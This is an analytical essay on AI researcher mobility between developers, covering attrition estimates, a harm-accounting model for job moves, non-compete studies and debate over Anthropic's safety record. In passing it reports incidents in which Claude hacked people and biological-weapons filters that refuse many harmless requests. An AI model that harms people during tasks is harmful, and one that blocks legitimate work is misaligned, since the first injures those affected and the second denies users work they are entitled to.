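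OpenAI hires 5.7 people for each one who leaves, so it grows by 4.7 people per departure. Dividing its growth rate of 97 percent by 4.7 gives its departures as a share of the staff it had at the start of the year, about 21 percent. Anthropic grows by 21 people per departure, so its growth rate of 152 percent gives a share of about 7 percent. These estimates are rough because they combine growth over several years with hiring ratios for 2025 alone. Anthropic still has the lower departure rate, but its advantage over OpenAI is less than threefold, compared with nearly fourfold in hiring ratios.

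Zeki also found what Nolan calls a net loss at DeepMind in large language models and multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text. Specialists in these areas made up 19.2 percent of departures and 15.6 percent of arrivals. But more people joined than left. If two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind would have lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 departures. The number of these specialists therefore probably rose, though their share of the staff may have fallen.

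The AlphaFold team's losses also look less dramatic as a yearly rate. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, the version that made the system famous, named 29 authors, 13 of whom have left DeepMind. The team therefore lost about 11 percent of its remaining members a year, while the Llama team lost about half. DeepMind had also moved most of the AlphaFold2 authors to other projects, so the original team would have broken up even if nobody had resigned.

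None of this shows that the newcomers are as good as the people they replace. Zeki's count also excludes managers and executives, so it may not include someone as senior as Dean. A developer can lose several of its most influential scientists without much change in its ratio.

### Retention and moves between rivals

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, found that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, Anthropic loses about 11 percent of its remaining recruits each year, DeepMind 12 percent, OpenAI 18 percent and Meta 20 percent.

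OpenAI's attrition rate is close to the 21 percent estimated from Zeki's figures, and Anthropic's is somewhat higher than the 7 percent estimated from them. The AlphaFold2 authors seem to have left DeepMind at about the same rate as its other employees.

These figures come from LinkedIn profiles that people write themselves, and they include staff who do no research. They cover 2023 and 2024, before Google's best-known departures. LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately, so SignalFire used the whole company, and the 64 percent covers Meta's sales staff as well as its scientists.

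The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Three months after Meta came last of the four on retention, *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (Semafor, 2025) used a new SignalFire report to call Meta "Best in Show", because two engineers had joined for each one who left. Semafor set aside Anthropic and OpenAI, which were growing faster, because their small staffs and short histories make retention hard to judge.

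SignalFire claimed that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire's note on its methods mentions no adjustment for the companies' sizes, so the ratios may partly reflect those sizes rather than a preference for Anthropic.

If company A has 4,000 engineers, company B has 500, and 1 percent of each company's engineers move to the other each year, then 40 people go from A to B and 5 go from B to A. The ratio is 8 to 1, even though an engineer at either company is equally likely to switch. Dividing each flow by the number of engineers at the company they left corrects for this, and here gives a ratio of 1 to 1. SignalFire acknowledged part of the problem when it described DeepMind's team as larger and "ripe for movement".

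Growth also distorts the ratio, because a company that is doubling in size has many more jobs to offer. If Anthropic made a quarter of all the hires in the field, we would expect about a quarter of the researchers leaving DeepMind to go there, even if they had no special preference for it. Zeki's figure of 25 percent is hard to interpret unless we know Anthropic's share of the field's hiring.

The raw numbers are still the right ones for estimating displacement, because 40 departing engineers take the same skills with them whatever the size of their old employer. The adjusted ratio is better evidence of what researchers want, including whether a reputation for safety attracts them.

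### Concentrated hiring and changing leaders

Hiring of AI workers has become more concentrated. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of about 535 million employment records to trace moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. They counted a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. The 10 percent of companies that hired the most AI workers made 55.8 percent of these hires in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022.

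Companies that had already hired many AI workers attracted slightly more than a proportional share of new ones. In the model Li and colleagues fitted to the American data, a company with twice as many past AI hires as another attracts 2.06 times as many new ones. For other kinds of work, the figure is 1.95.

But the leading companies changed often. Li and colleagues scored each company with PageRank, a method that gives a high score to companies that hire from other high-scoring companies. In an average year, 27 percent of the American companies in the top tenth for AI dropped out of it by the next year, compared with just under 10 percent for other work. In Southeast Asia, 68 percent dropped out.

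Something similar happened more recently to DeepMind, whose share of research and advanced engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26, according to Zeki. A company can therefore lose its lead in the competition for talent fairly quickly, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to weaken a particular developer. But most of the workers go to the few other companies that do most of the hiring, so this is less encouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI in general.

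This study covers a much broader group than the people who build advanced models. Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American companies in 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the data because neither was listed on a stock exchange. The study also leaves out moves between its three regions. It stops at 2022 because records of later moves are less complete, so it misses nearly all of the competition after ChatGPT launched.

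### Start-ups and the way back

Some of the best-known researchers to leave have started their own companies. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. The company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that an unusually large number of DeepMind's researchers were setting up companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

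A start-up may remain close to the company its founders left. *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind's top researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, provides its cloud computing and will collaborate with it on research into machine-learning systems. Discovery Loop plans to automate machine-learning experiments first and then apply the results to fields such as chip design and drug discovery. The four employees Google lost haven't moved to safer research, and Google may still benefit from their work.

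Other founders soon return to a large developer. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 20 people from OpenAI. The start-up raised about $2 billion, but four of its co-founders left within a year.

| Co-founder | Left Thinking Machines Lab | Next employer | Later move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | October 2025 | Meta | |
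| Barret Zoph | January 2026 | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | January 2026 | OpenAI | Meta, August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | July 2026 | OpenAI | |

Tulloch had worked at Meta before, according to the business site Verdict. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* reports that researcher Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI with Zoph and Metz, and that OpenAI had been arranging the hires for weeks. Zoph and Metz, both co-founders, moved again within eight months. 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026) describes Zoph's move to DeepMind as a return to the company where his AI career began, and MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) reports Metz's move to Meta. Constantin's *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (2026) reports that Weng rejoined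 OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement.

Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that emphasises safety, had a similar loss. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and others. Meta hired Gross in June 2025 after failing to buy the company. Large developers also try to stop people from leaving for start-ups. OpenAI reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million, plus equity worth $20 million or more, to keep researchers from joining Sutskever.

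Some people who leave later return. One in five of the AI software engineers Google hired in 2025 had worked there before, according to TechRadar's *Quite a few of the AI software engineers hired by Google*. Former employees make unusually good replacements because they already know the company's tools and many of its staff. Google rehired Shazeer but later lost him a second time.

A researcher's move to a start-up may reduce capabilities work at the large developers for only a year or two if the researcher then goes back. News reports of such returns tend to cover famous founders of well-funded companies, whom large developers have the most reason to pursue. They don't show how many ordinary engineers at these start-ups go back.

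### Chinese developers

There is little sign that American researchers are moving to China in large numbers, which could put their work beyond the reach of American rules and public opinion. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* examined more than 10,000 researchers with papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, a leading AI conference. It defined a researcher's origin as the country of their first degree. For every researcher of American origin working in China, 30 of Chinese origin worked in the United States, down from 46 in 2022.

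China's share of these researchers nevertheless rose from 27 to 41 percent in three years, while the American share fell from 46 to 34 percent. China is training more researchers and keeping more of them. In 2025, 69 percent of the researchers of Chinese origin worked in China, up from 57 percent in 2022. Graduates who stay in China add to its AI research without having left an American company.

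The Carnegie figures don't record moves between named employers, and they include only people who publish. DeepMind has tightened its publication rules and holds back some sensitive papers for six months, so data of this kind may miss more of its researchers now than in 2022.

Researchers in China also seem to move mostly between domestic companies. Tech星球's *字节腾讯阿里AI人才大迁徙* (2026) reports that in one year nearly 70 technical staff left Seed, the ByteDance team that builds the company's main AI models, and that nearly 30 joined a single large Chinese company. Feng Jiashi, who led Seed's basic research on vision, and at least two engineers went to Tencent. A smaller number joined Alibaba, and others founded companies, mostly to build applications rather than general-purpose models. A recruiter told Tech星球 that ByteDance's departures attract attention partly because its AI workforce is so large.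 Company size causes a similar problem with SignalFire's ratios.

### Universities, governments and independent testers

Researchers who move between universities and industry have mostly gone to industry. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publications to US Census Bureau employment records. The share who worked in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Moves out of universities accelerated after 2017, mainly because young researchers joined firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees.

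Pay is one obstacle to going back to a university. In 2021 the top 1 percent of AI researchers in industry earned at least $1.94 million a year, compared with $392,000 for the top 1 percent in universities (both in 2015 dollars). Akcigit and colleagues found that people who moved to industry for good wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year and obtained more than six times as many patents, so many of them would be hard to follow through their papers just after they moved.

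Akcigit and colleagues don't report how many researchers return to universities. The growth of industry's share makes a large return unlikely, but industry could have grown by hiring new graduates even if many researchers went back. Zeki's and SignalFire's published figures don't separate moves to government, so they don't show whether public institutes that test AI models are gaining many people from the companies they examine.

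The evidence on researchers who move to independent safety bodies consists of individual cases. Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team in August 2026 for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026) quotes him as saying he had enjoyed the job and had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because the stakes were so high. At METR he plans to study how models come to have aims their makers didn't intend, and whether current precautions are good enough. His colleague Bilal Chughtai also resigned and planned to help more people work on preventing catastrophes caused by AI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026).

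Both of them left a developer but stayed in AI. Displacement is close to zero for someone like Engels, since he took his skills to an organisation that evaluates advanced models instead of selling them. His case also shows how much choice such people have. Two leading developers made him offers, and a researcher who cared less about safety could easily have accepted one.

### How many leave AI altogether

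No published figure separates researchers who leave AI from those who move elsewhere in the field. The upper limit of 40 percent from Zeki's data applies to one company in one year, and it includes everyone who went to Microsoft, Mistral, a start-up, a university or METR, along with anyone who retired or became a schoolteacher. Tech星球 mentions Chinese AI specialists who take jobs in traditional industries but gives no number, and many of them may still work on AI.

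Public profiles are an unreliable guide to where departing researchers go. A researcher who joins a rival has good reason to announce it, but one who stops working may leave an old profile unchanged for years and still appear to be employed. Others keep a new job secret until a start-up is ready to launch or a ban on joining rivals has expired. Zeki acknowledges that it may undercount research staff because it relies on public information. If the people it misses are more likely than others to have left the field, the true share of departing researchers who left the field is higher than its data suggest.

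Government records could solve part of this problem. The ones Akcigit and colleagues used show a person's employer and earnings every quarter, even if the person doesn't publish or have a LinkedIn profile. Researchers could use them to count how many people leave a group of AI developers for jobs in unrelated industries. But confidentiality rules limit what they could publish about a single company, and the records show only where people worked and what they earned.

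They don't show why anyone left. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about poaching by rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the attraction of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. Safety wasn't among these reasons, but it was the main one for Engels. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes how another DeepMind safety researcher, Alex Turner, resigned over the company's deal with the Pentagon. People who resign in protest have more reason to explain themselves than people who leave for money, so public statements probably exaggerate how often safety is the motive.

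Motives are especially hard to judge in moves to Anthropic, which has a reputation for safety and offers the prospect of valuable shares. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has worried that some recruits come for the money rather than the mission. Zeki's 25 percent figure does not separate researchers who chose Anthropic for its safety policies from those who chose it for the shares.

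## What changes when a researcher joins or founds another developer

At least 60 percent of the people who recently left Google DeepMind joined another large developer. A move like that can increase total harm even if the new employer is safer than DeepMind.

### The sum for a single move

Call the work a researcher would have done at the old company in a year one unit of progress. Each company has a harm rate, h, which is the harm that one unit of progress does there. The old company loses only the unreplaced share, u. The new company gains an additional share, a, which is the progress it makes beyond what it would have made without this person. The additional share is usually below 1, because the new company would otherwise have hired somebody else for part of the work. The move changes total harm by:

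change in harm = (a × h_new) − (u × h_old)

In an example with invented numbers, the unreplaced share is 0.3 and the old company's harm rate is 1.5, while the additional share is 0.5 and the new company's harm rate is 1. The old company then does 0.45 less harm and the new one does 0.5 more, so total harm rises by 0.05 even though the new company's harm rate is a third lower. If the researcher leaves AI instead, the additional share is zero and total harm falls by 0.45.

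In this example, the move would reduce harm only if the new company's harm rate were below 0.9, which is 40 percent lower than the old company's. If the two shares were equal, any rate lower than the old company's would be enough. The labour-market formula gives the same share for a hire as for a departure, so the shares should be about equal when two similar companies recruit in the same market. The additional share is probably larger when an established company with many applicants loses someone to a young rival that has money and chips but few people who have trained a large model.

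Nobody has measured a harm rate, and safety grades are a poor substitute for one.

### The chain of vacancies

The old company may also replace the researcher by hiring from other employers in the field. In the example, it makes up for 0.7 of a researcher. If all of that comes from other employers, they lose 0.7 of a researcher but keep the 0.5 that the new company would otherwise have hired from them, so their net loss is 0.2.

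If the researcher leaves AI instead, the whole field shrinks by about 0.67 of a researcher, by the earlier estimate. Of that, the old company loses 0.3 and other employers lose 0.37. The table shows how the total depends on what those employers do.

| Who else loses staff | Harm rate of their work | Move to the safer developer | Departure from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| Other developers | 1 | −0.15 | −0.82 |
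| University groups doing harmless research | 0 | +0.05 | −0.45 |
| Independent testers who prevent harm | −1 | +0.25 | −0.08 |

Joining or founding another developer reduces harm if other developers end up short of staff, but increases it most if independent testers do. Leaving AI altogether is better in every row of the table, but it achieves little when the old company replaces the researcher with people who were checking AI systems.

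A developer that loses researchers may have too few people to use its chips, which gives it an obvious reason to rent them to rivals. Those rivals would then speed up even if they hired none of the people who left. SpaceX, which owns xAI, rents its Colossus data centre to Anthropic for training Claude models, according to *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026). There is no evidence that xAI's loss of researchers led to this deal.

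### Ideas, matching and competition

In the sum, only one company at a time benefits from a researcher's contribution. But the old company keeps the ideas the researcher taught colleagues, and the new one learns them too. Li and colleagues cite research on "learning by hiring", in which firms gain technical know-how by recruiting engineers from employers that have it. If those ideas are worth another 0.1 of a unit to the new company, the increase in harm in the example triples, from 0.05 to 0.15.

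When researchers move, the new developer does not always adopt the ideas they bring. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, trace the careers of about 60 prominent people across some 40 organisations. Jared Kaplan worked out scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power, while he was at OpenAI. After he co-founded Anthropic, they became the basis of its strategy, so both companies planned their models with the same tool. Igor Babuschkin brought experience of reinforcement learning from DeepMind to xAI, but Fletcher and Khan found no sign that xAI applied it systematically.

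A researcher may also be better suited to the new job. If the better fit raises their additional contribution by 20 percent, the additional share rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which again brings the increase in harm to 0.15. People who move only for higher pay may bring no such gain.

The largest omission is the effect on the rest of the field. Suppose 1,000 researchers each contribute one unit of work a year at an average harm rate of 1.5, for a total harm of 1,500. If ten of them found a company and each move adds 0.05, the total rises by 0.5. If the new competitor also makes its rivals rush, and this raises the average harm rate by 1 percent, that adds another 15. If its example instead makes them more careful and lowers the rate by 1 percent, it prevents 15. The founders' influence on other companies can therefore matter thirty times as much as moving their own work.

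### Evidence from non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining or starting a rival for some time after leaving. American states differ in how readily courts enforce these agreements, and the rules have changed many times, usually because of a court decision. Economists can therefore compare states before and after a change to see what happens when moving to a rival becomes harder.

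*Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) studied every change in how readily states enforced noncompetes from 1991 to 2014. After a typical change that made noncompetes easier to enforce, a state produced 16 to 18 percent fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. The effect grew over time and lasted for at least ten years. The number of important patents fell by at least as much as the number of minor ones.

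Johnson and colleagues checked whether companies were just keeping more inventions secret by looking at drugs and medical devices, where firms patent nearly everything because competitors can easily copy a product. Patenting fell there too. Patenting also didn't just move to other states. The researchers estimate that if every state tightened its rules by the typical amount, patenting in an average area of technology would fall by 23 percent.

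Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also found a large decline using changes in state law. The table gives their results for the five years after a typical tightening.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Company patents | −14% |
| Company patents in older fields of technology | about −13% |
| Company patents in young fields, such as much of modern software | −32% |
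| Share of inventors who change employer | −31% |
| The same share at firms with venture capital | −64% |
| Productivity of listed firms | −6% |

Johnson and colleagues found that with non-competes, firms invested more in research and development but produced fewer patents. The extra investment fits the argument that a firm will spend more on research if its staff can't take the results to a competitor. Patenting probably fell because less knowledge passed between firms. The fall was twice as large for patents that built on another American firm's work as for patents that didn't, and patenting fell most in the fields where inventors' moves fell most. Johnson and colleagues also found that fewer new businesses formed, while Reinmuth and Rockall found little evidence of a decline.

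If the drop in moves caused the whole 14 percent decline, each 1 percent drop in moves reduced patenting by about 0.4 percent. This suggests that when researchers move from one AI developer to another, the company they leave may slow down, but the field as a whole probably speeds up.

The size of the effect may be different for AI. Johnson and colleagues' data on law changes stop in 2014, and AI developers keep many of their methods secret, so those methods don't appear in patents. Their ideas also spread through published papers and models that anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, where courts won't enforce non-competes, so their American staff can already change jobs about as freely as the law allows.

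Stricter limits on changing jobs might slow AI research, but they would also keep worried researchers at careless companies. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2025), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, found that enforceable non-competes reduce job changes and also lower pay, because workers lose the outside offers they could bargain with. Employees who can't credibly threaten to leave also have less power to change their employer's safety policy.

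### The founding of Anthropic

Between December 2020 and February 2021, a group of senior staff left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. They included Dario Amodei, vice-president of research; Daniela Amodei, vice-president of safety and policy; Tom Brown, lead author of the paper on the language model GPT-3; and Kaplan. Fletcher and Khan call this the most important personnel event in the development of advanced AI. The founders disagreed with OpenAI about safety and, according to Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), about how it released and commercialised its models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reports that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the start.

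This case seems to be the most promising one for the transfer version of the argument, since a whole team of capabilities and safety researchers moved to an employer they had designed to be careful. But OpenAI still launched ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two years after they left, though it might have done so sooner if they had stayed.

At Anthropic, the additional share was far more than the founders' own work, because the company attracted staff and money on a huge scale. It raised more than $81 billion when it went public on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Without Anthropic, some of those people and some of that money would have gone to other developers, but surely not all.

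The founders' departure therefore almost certainly increased total capabilities work. It made AI safer only if it lowered harm rates at Anthropic or elsewhere by enough to offset that increase.

### The argument that Anthropic raised standards

Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company shows that advanced AI can be built responsibly and so raises expectations of everyone else. He believes this works much better for a company whose models are among the best. According to Vox, Anthropic also builds such models because it thinks leading on safety requires working on them directly rather than only writing papers.

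The clearest example of influence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make biological weapons, and to hold back a risky model until it had strong enough protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the policy as the first of its kind and reports that other leading companies followed with their own versions. This is some evidence that companies push one another to raise safety standards, though voluntary policies may change a company's documents more than its behaviour.

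In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a long reply to one of its critics, Nathan Calvin, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces on thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company business in the previous year:

- Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but released none of them generally until June, giving them only to selected partners who used them to strengthen their defences against hackers. Amodei thinks this cost much of a lead of several months.
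- Its filters against biological weapons block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own more permissive models.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they operate through other countries.
- It played a key part in passing SB 53, a Californian law on AI, at a time when such laws were unpopular, and argued for a stronger version.

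Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but notes that in several cases other considerations left the company little choice. The first three are evidence that Anthropic's own harm rate is lower than it might otherwise be. They are less useful as evidence about its rivals, and competitors that advertise looser filters have not followed its example. SB 53 is better evidence of influence, because a law applies to other developers regardless of their opinion of Anthropic.

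Fletcher and Khan also credit the company with a serious programme of safety research. It includes Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge its answers against written principles. It also includes research into what happens inside a model, led by Chris Olah, who had done similar work at Google and OpenAI. Other developers can use published methods like these, so the ideas a researcher takes to another developer can reduce harm as well as increase it.

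### The argument that it intensified competition

Fletcher and Khan think the new company also sped up the product race that its founders had partly hoped to moderate. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, describes a longer sequence, in which people created OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. Each founder could believe that adding a more trustworthy competitor would help, but this left four companies competing. This history is simplified, but it shows how people can use the transfer argument to justify a new company whenever they distrust the existing ones.

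But Anthropic didn't start the race to sell AI. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and released GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, in June 2021. ChatGPT had been available for more than seven months when Anthropic released Claude 2, its first model open to the general public, in July 2023. Anyone who argues that Anthropic accelerated the race has to point mainly to what it did later.

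Most of that charge concerns recursive self-improvement. The Center for AI Safety argues that Anthropic, by concentrating on coding, has advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that Anthropic's investor prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next, and that in September Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code. If rivals adopt the same methods to keep up, the harm Anthropic causes extends well beyond its own models.

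Competition seems to have changed Anthropic too. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, even if other developers carried on. In May 2025, Obsolete reported that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 without first setting out the next level of protections in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that promise. In February 2026, it dropped its promise that it would pause even if others didn't. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Kaplan as saying that such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

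Kaplan's reasoning is the older chemist's argument to George, applied to a company instead of a scientist. But Anthropic's rivals can make the same argument about Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which looser commitments speed up AI development and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further.

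Anthropic's presence may also make other developers look more respectable. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who said that if a company this worried about AI builds it anyway, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Shapira was debating Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem but would still prefer that nobody was working towards superintelligence.

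Both sides can cite developers' policies on military work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed that policy between 2024 and 2026. Yet Anthropic also took a great risk with its business by refusing a government demand to remove some restrictions on the models the US military uses. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) describes the legal battle that followed.

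### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build recursively self-improving AI while warning that such systems could escape human control. It also says the company has used its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, quietly weakened its pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it.

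At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and the total soon passed 1,000. Signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Max Tegmark. Tegmark told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public but boast to investors about self-improvement in private. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the newspaper.

The length of the list is weaker evidence than it looks. Dellinger argues that the wording is vague enough for people with opposite aims to sign. Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement for faster AI development, fears that Anthropic will impose safety rules on everyone, while others signed because they think it isn't careful enough. Some names may also be missing. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said that many safety groups agreed in private but feared losing future funding. The researcher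 Nathan Lambert thinks Anthropic is seeking power but found the statement too strong to sign. Exame also points out that the letter is an accusation about the company's conduct and doesn't test its models.

Anthropic's prospectus supports the charge that it is racing to build self-improving AI, and its successive policies support the charge that it has weakened its pledges. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. According to Mint, the Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, while Amodei says the company wanted SB 53 to be stronger.

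In his reply to Calvin, written before the statement, Amodei answers some of the same complaints. He regards Anthropic's chip-design team and its deals for $500 billion of computing power as ordinary business, and defends the revised scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He concedes that the company could have handled other matters better. These include a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws, and a letter to Congress that attributed incidents in which Claude had hacked people to a faulty set-up rather than to the model's aims.

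Even if the statement is right, a researcher might reduce harm by moving to Anthropic, because that depends on how the two companies compare, and neither has to be safe. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may be the best available option and still fall short of what the danger requires. He writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi) that Anthropic's technical staff have a much greater sense of responsibility than people at other developers, and that OpenAI's cultural problems are deeper.

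Jacob Coxon, who worked at both companies and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, drew a similar contrast but reached a harsher conclusion. Fortune (2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's staff haven't absorbed how much is at stake, while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, better understanding hasn't lowered Anthropic's harm rate by much, and a move from OpenAI to Anthropic would have little chance of meeting the 40 percent threshold in the example.

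### One careful developer or many

Suppose a careful developer does 1 unit of harm per unit of work and a careless one does 1.5. Each has 100 researchers, and each researcher contributes one unit of work, so the two developers do 250 units of harm in total. If all 200 researchers worked for the careful developer and their productivity stayed the same, the harm would fall to 200 units. If working together made them more than 25 percent more productive, the harm would exceed the original 250.

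Researchers would probably gain something from working for the same developer, because rival developers hide their methods and so repeat one another's experiments. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei cite research on local clusters of technology workers which implies that a computer scientist in a large cluster produces considerably more patents than one in a medium-sized cluster. But those clusters contain many firms, and the non-compete studies suggest that people invent less when knowledge stays within one employer. A single dominant developer might therefore slow down over time.

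A developer with more good researchers might also become safer, because a lead over its competitors would let it wait. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos used up part of a lead that it would not have had with fewer good researchers. Under its 2026 policy, the company keeps its stricter promise only if it is ahead of its competitors, and even then could change its mind, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on thezvi. Fewer developers should also find it easier to agree on a slowdown. In October 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk all voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*, but each has reason to fear that a competitor would cheat.

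Concentrating talent at a careful developer is risky because that developer may not stay careful. xAI's fall in the AI Safety Index suggests that a company's standing can change quickly. Researchers who gathered at one company because of its policies would have no comparable employer to join if it abandoned those policies. Fewer outsiders might object, too. The Center for AI Safety claims that Anthropic's leaders are already almost the only funders of AI safety groups, and the company's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares. That money could pay for a great deal of safety work, but the groups that receive it may hesitate to criticise the company.

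Careless developers keep operating when their researchers leave. Suppose all 100 of the careless developer's researchers joined the careful one, with the same shares as in the first example. The careless developer would replace most of them and still have the equivalent of 70, while the careful one would have the equivalent of 150. Total harm would be 255 units, 5 more than before anyone moved. Concentrating researchers at the careful developer looks much better if the careless one can't refill its posts. If the careless developer replaced only 30 of the 100, total harm would fall to 195 units.

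## When the people who leave are the ones most worried about safety

The estimates so far don't account for differences in researchers' attitudes to risk. Someone who thinks AI could end in catastrophe has a reason to resign that most colleagues lack, so departures can change the mix of views among a company's staff as well as their number.

Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are strongly concerned about safety, and 50 of the 100 leave. The company loses 5 percent of its staff, but the concerned share falls from 10 percent to about 5.3 percent. By the earlier estimates, the company would be only about four days behind after a year, even if it replaced nobody. But it would have lost half of the people most likely to object to a dangerous plan. The table shows what happens when it starts hiring again.

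| Situation | Staff | Strongly concerned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the departures | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| After 50 concerned people leave | 950 | 50 | 5.3% |
| After hiring 50 people, 10% of them concerned | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| After doubling in size, with 10% of recruits concerned | 1,900 | 145 | 7.6% |
| After doubling in size, with 3% of recruits concerned | 1,900 | about 79 | 4.1% |

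Filling the 50 posts restores the company's speed but hardly changes the mix of opinions. If a fifth of the staff then leave each year regardless of their views, and a tenth of the recruits are worried about safety, the shortfall of worried staff takes about three years to halve. In a fast-growing company, the recruits' views soon matter more than those of the people who left. If the departures put off applicants who are worried about safety, the result could be the last row of the table.

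Gradual departures can have the same effect as a walkout. If 20 percent of the staff worried about safety and 10 percent of everyone else leave each year, the worried group's share of the staff falls from 10 percent to 5.8 percent in five years, not counting new hires.

How much this matters depends on how the company makes decisions. If it picks ten employees at random to review a new model, the departures lower the chance that at least one is strongly concerned from 65 percent to 42 percent. That drop is serious if one objector can delay a release. If the majority decides, the concerned staff would probably have lost the vote anyway. Companies don't choose reviewers at random, though, so losing the head of a safety team may matter more than losing 20 worried engineers.

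### OpenAI's safety teams in 2024

The best-known example is OpenAI. Its Superalignment team studied how to control AI systems more capable than all of humanity, and the company had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. About 95 percent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, published the following May, lists eight people known for their concerns about safety who had recently left. Four of them, including Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, appear not to have signed. Among eight typical employees, we would expect fewer than one non-signer. Transformer chose these people for their views, so the list can't show how much the people leaving OpenAI differed overall from those who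 stayed, but it suggests that the company was losing people who were willing to disagree with nearly all their colleagues.

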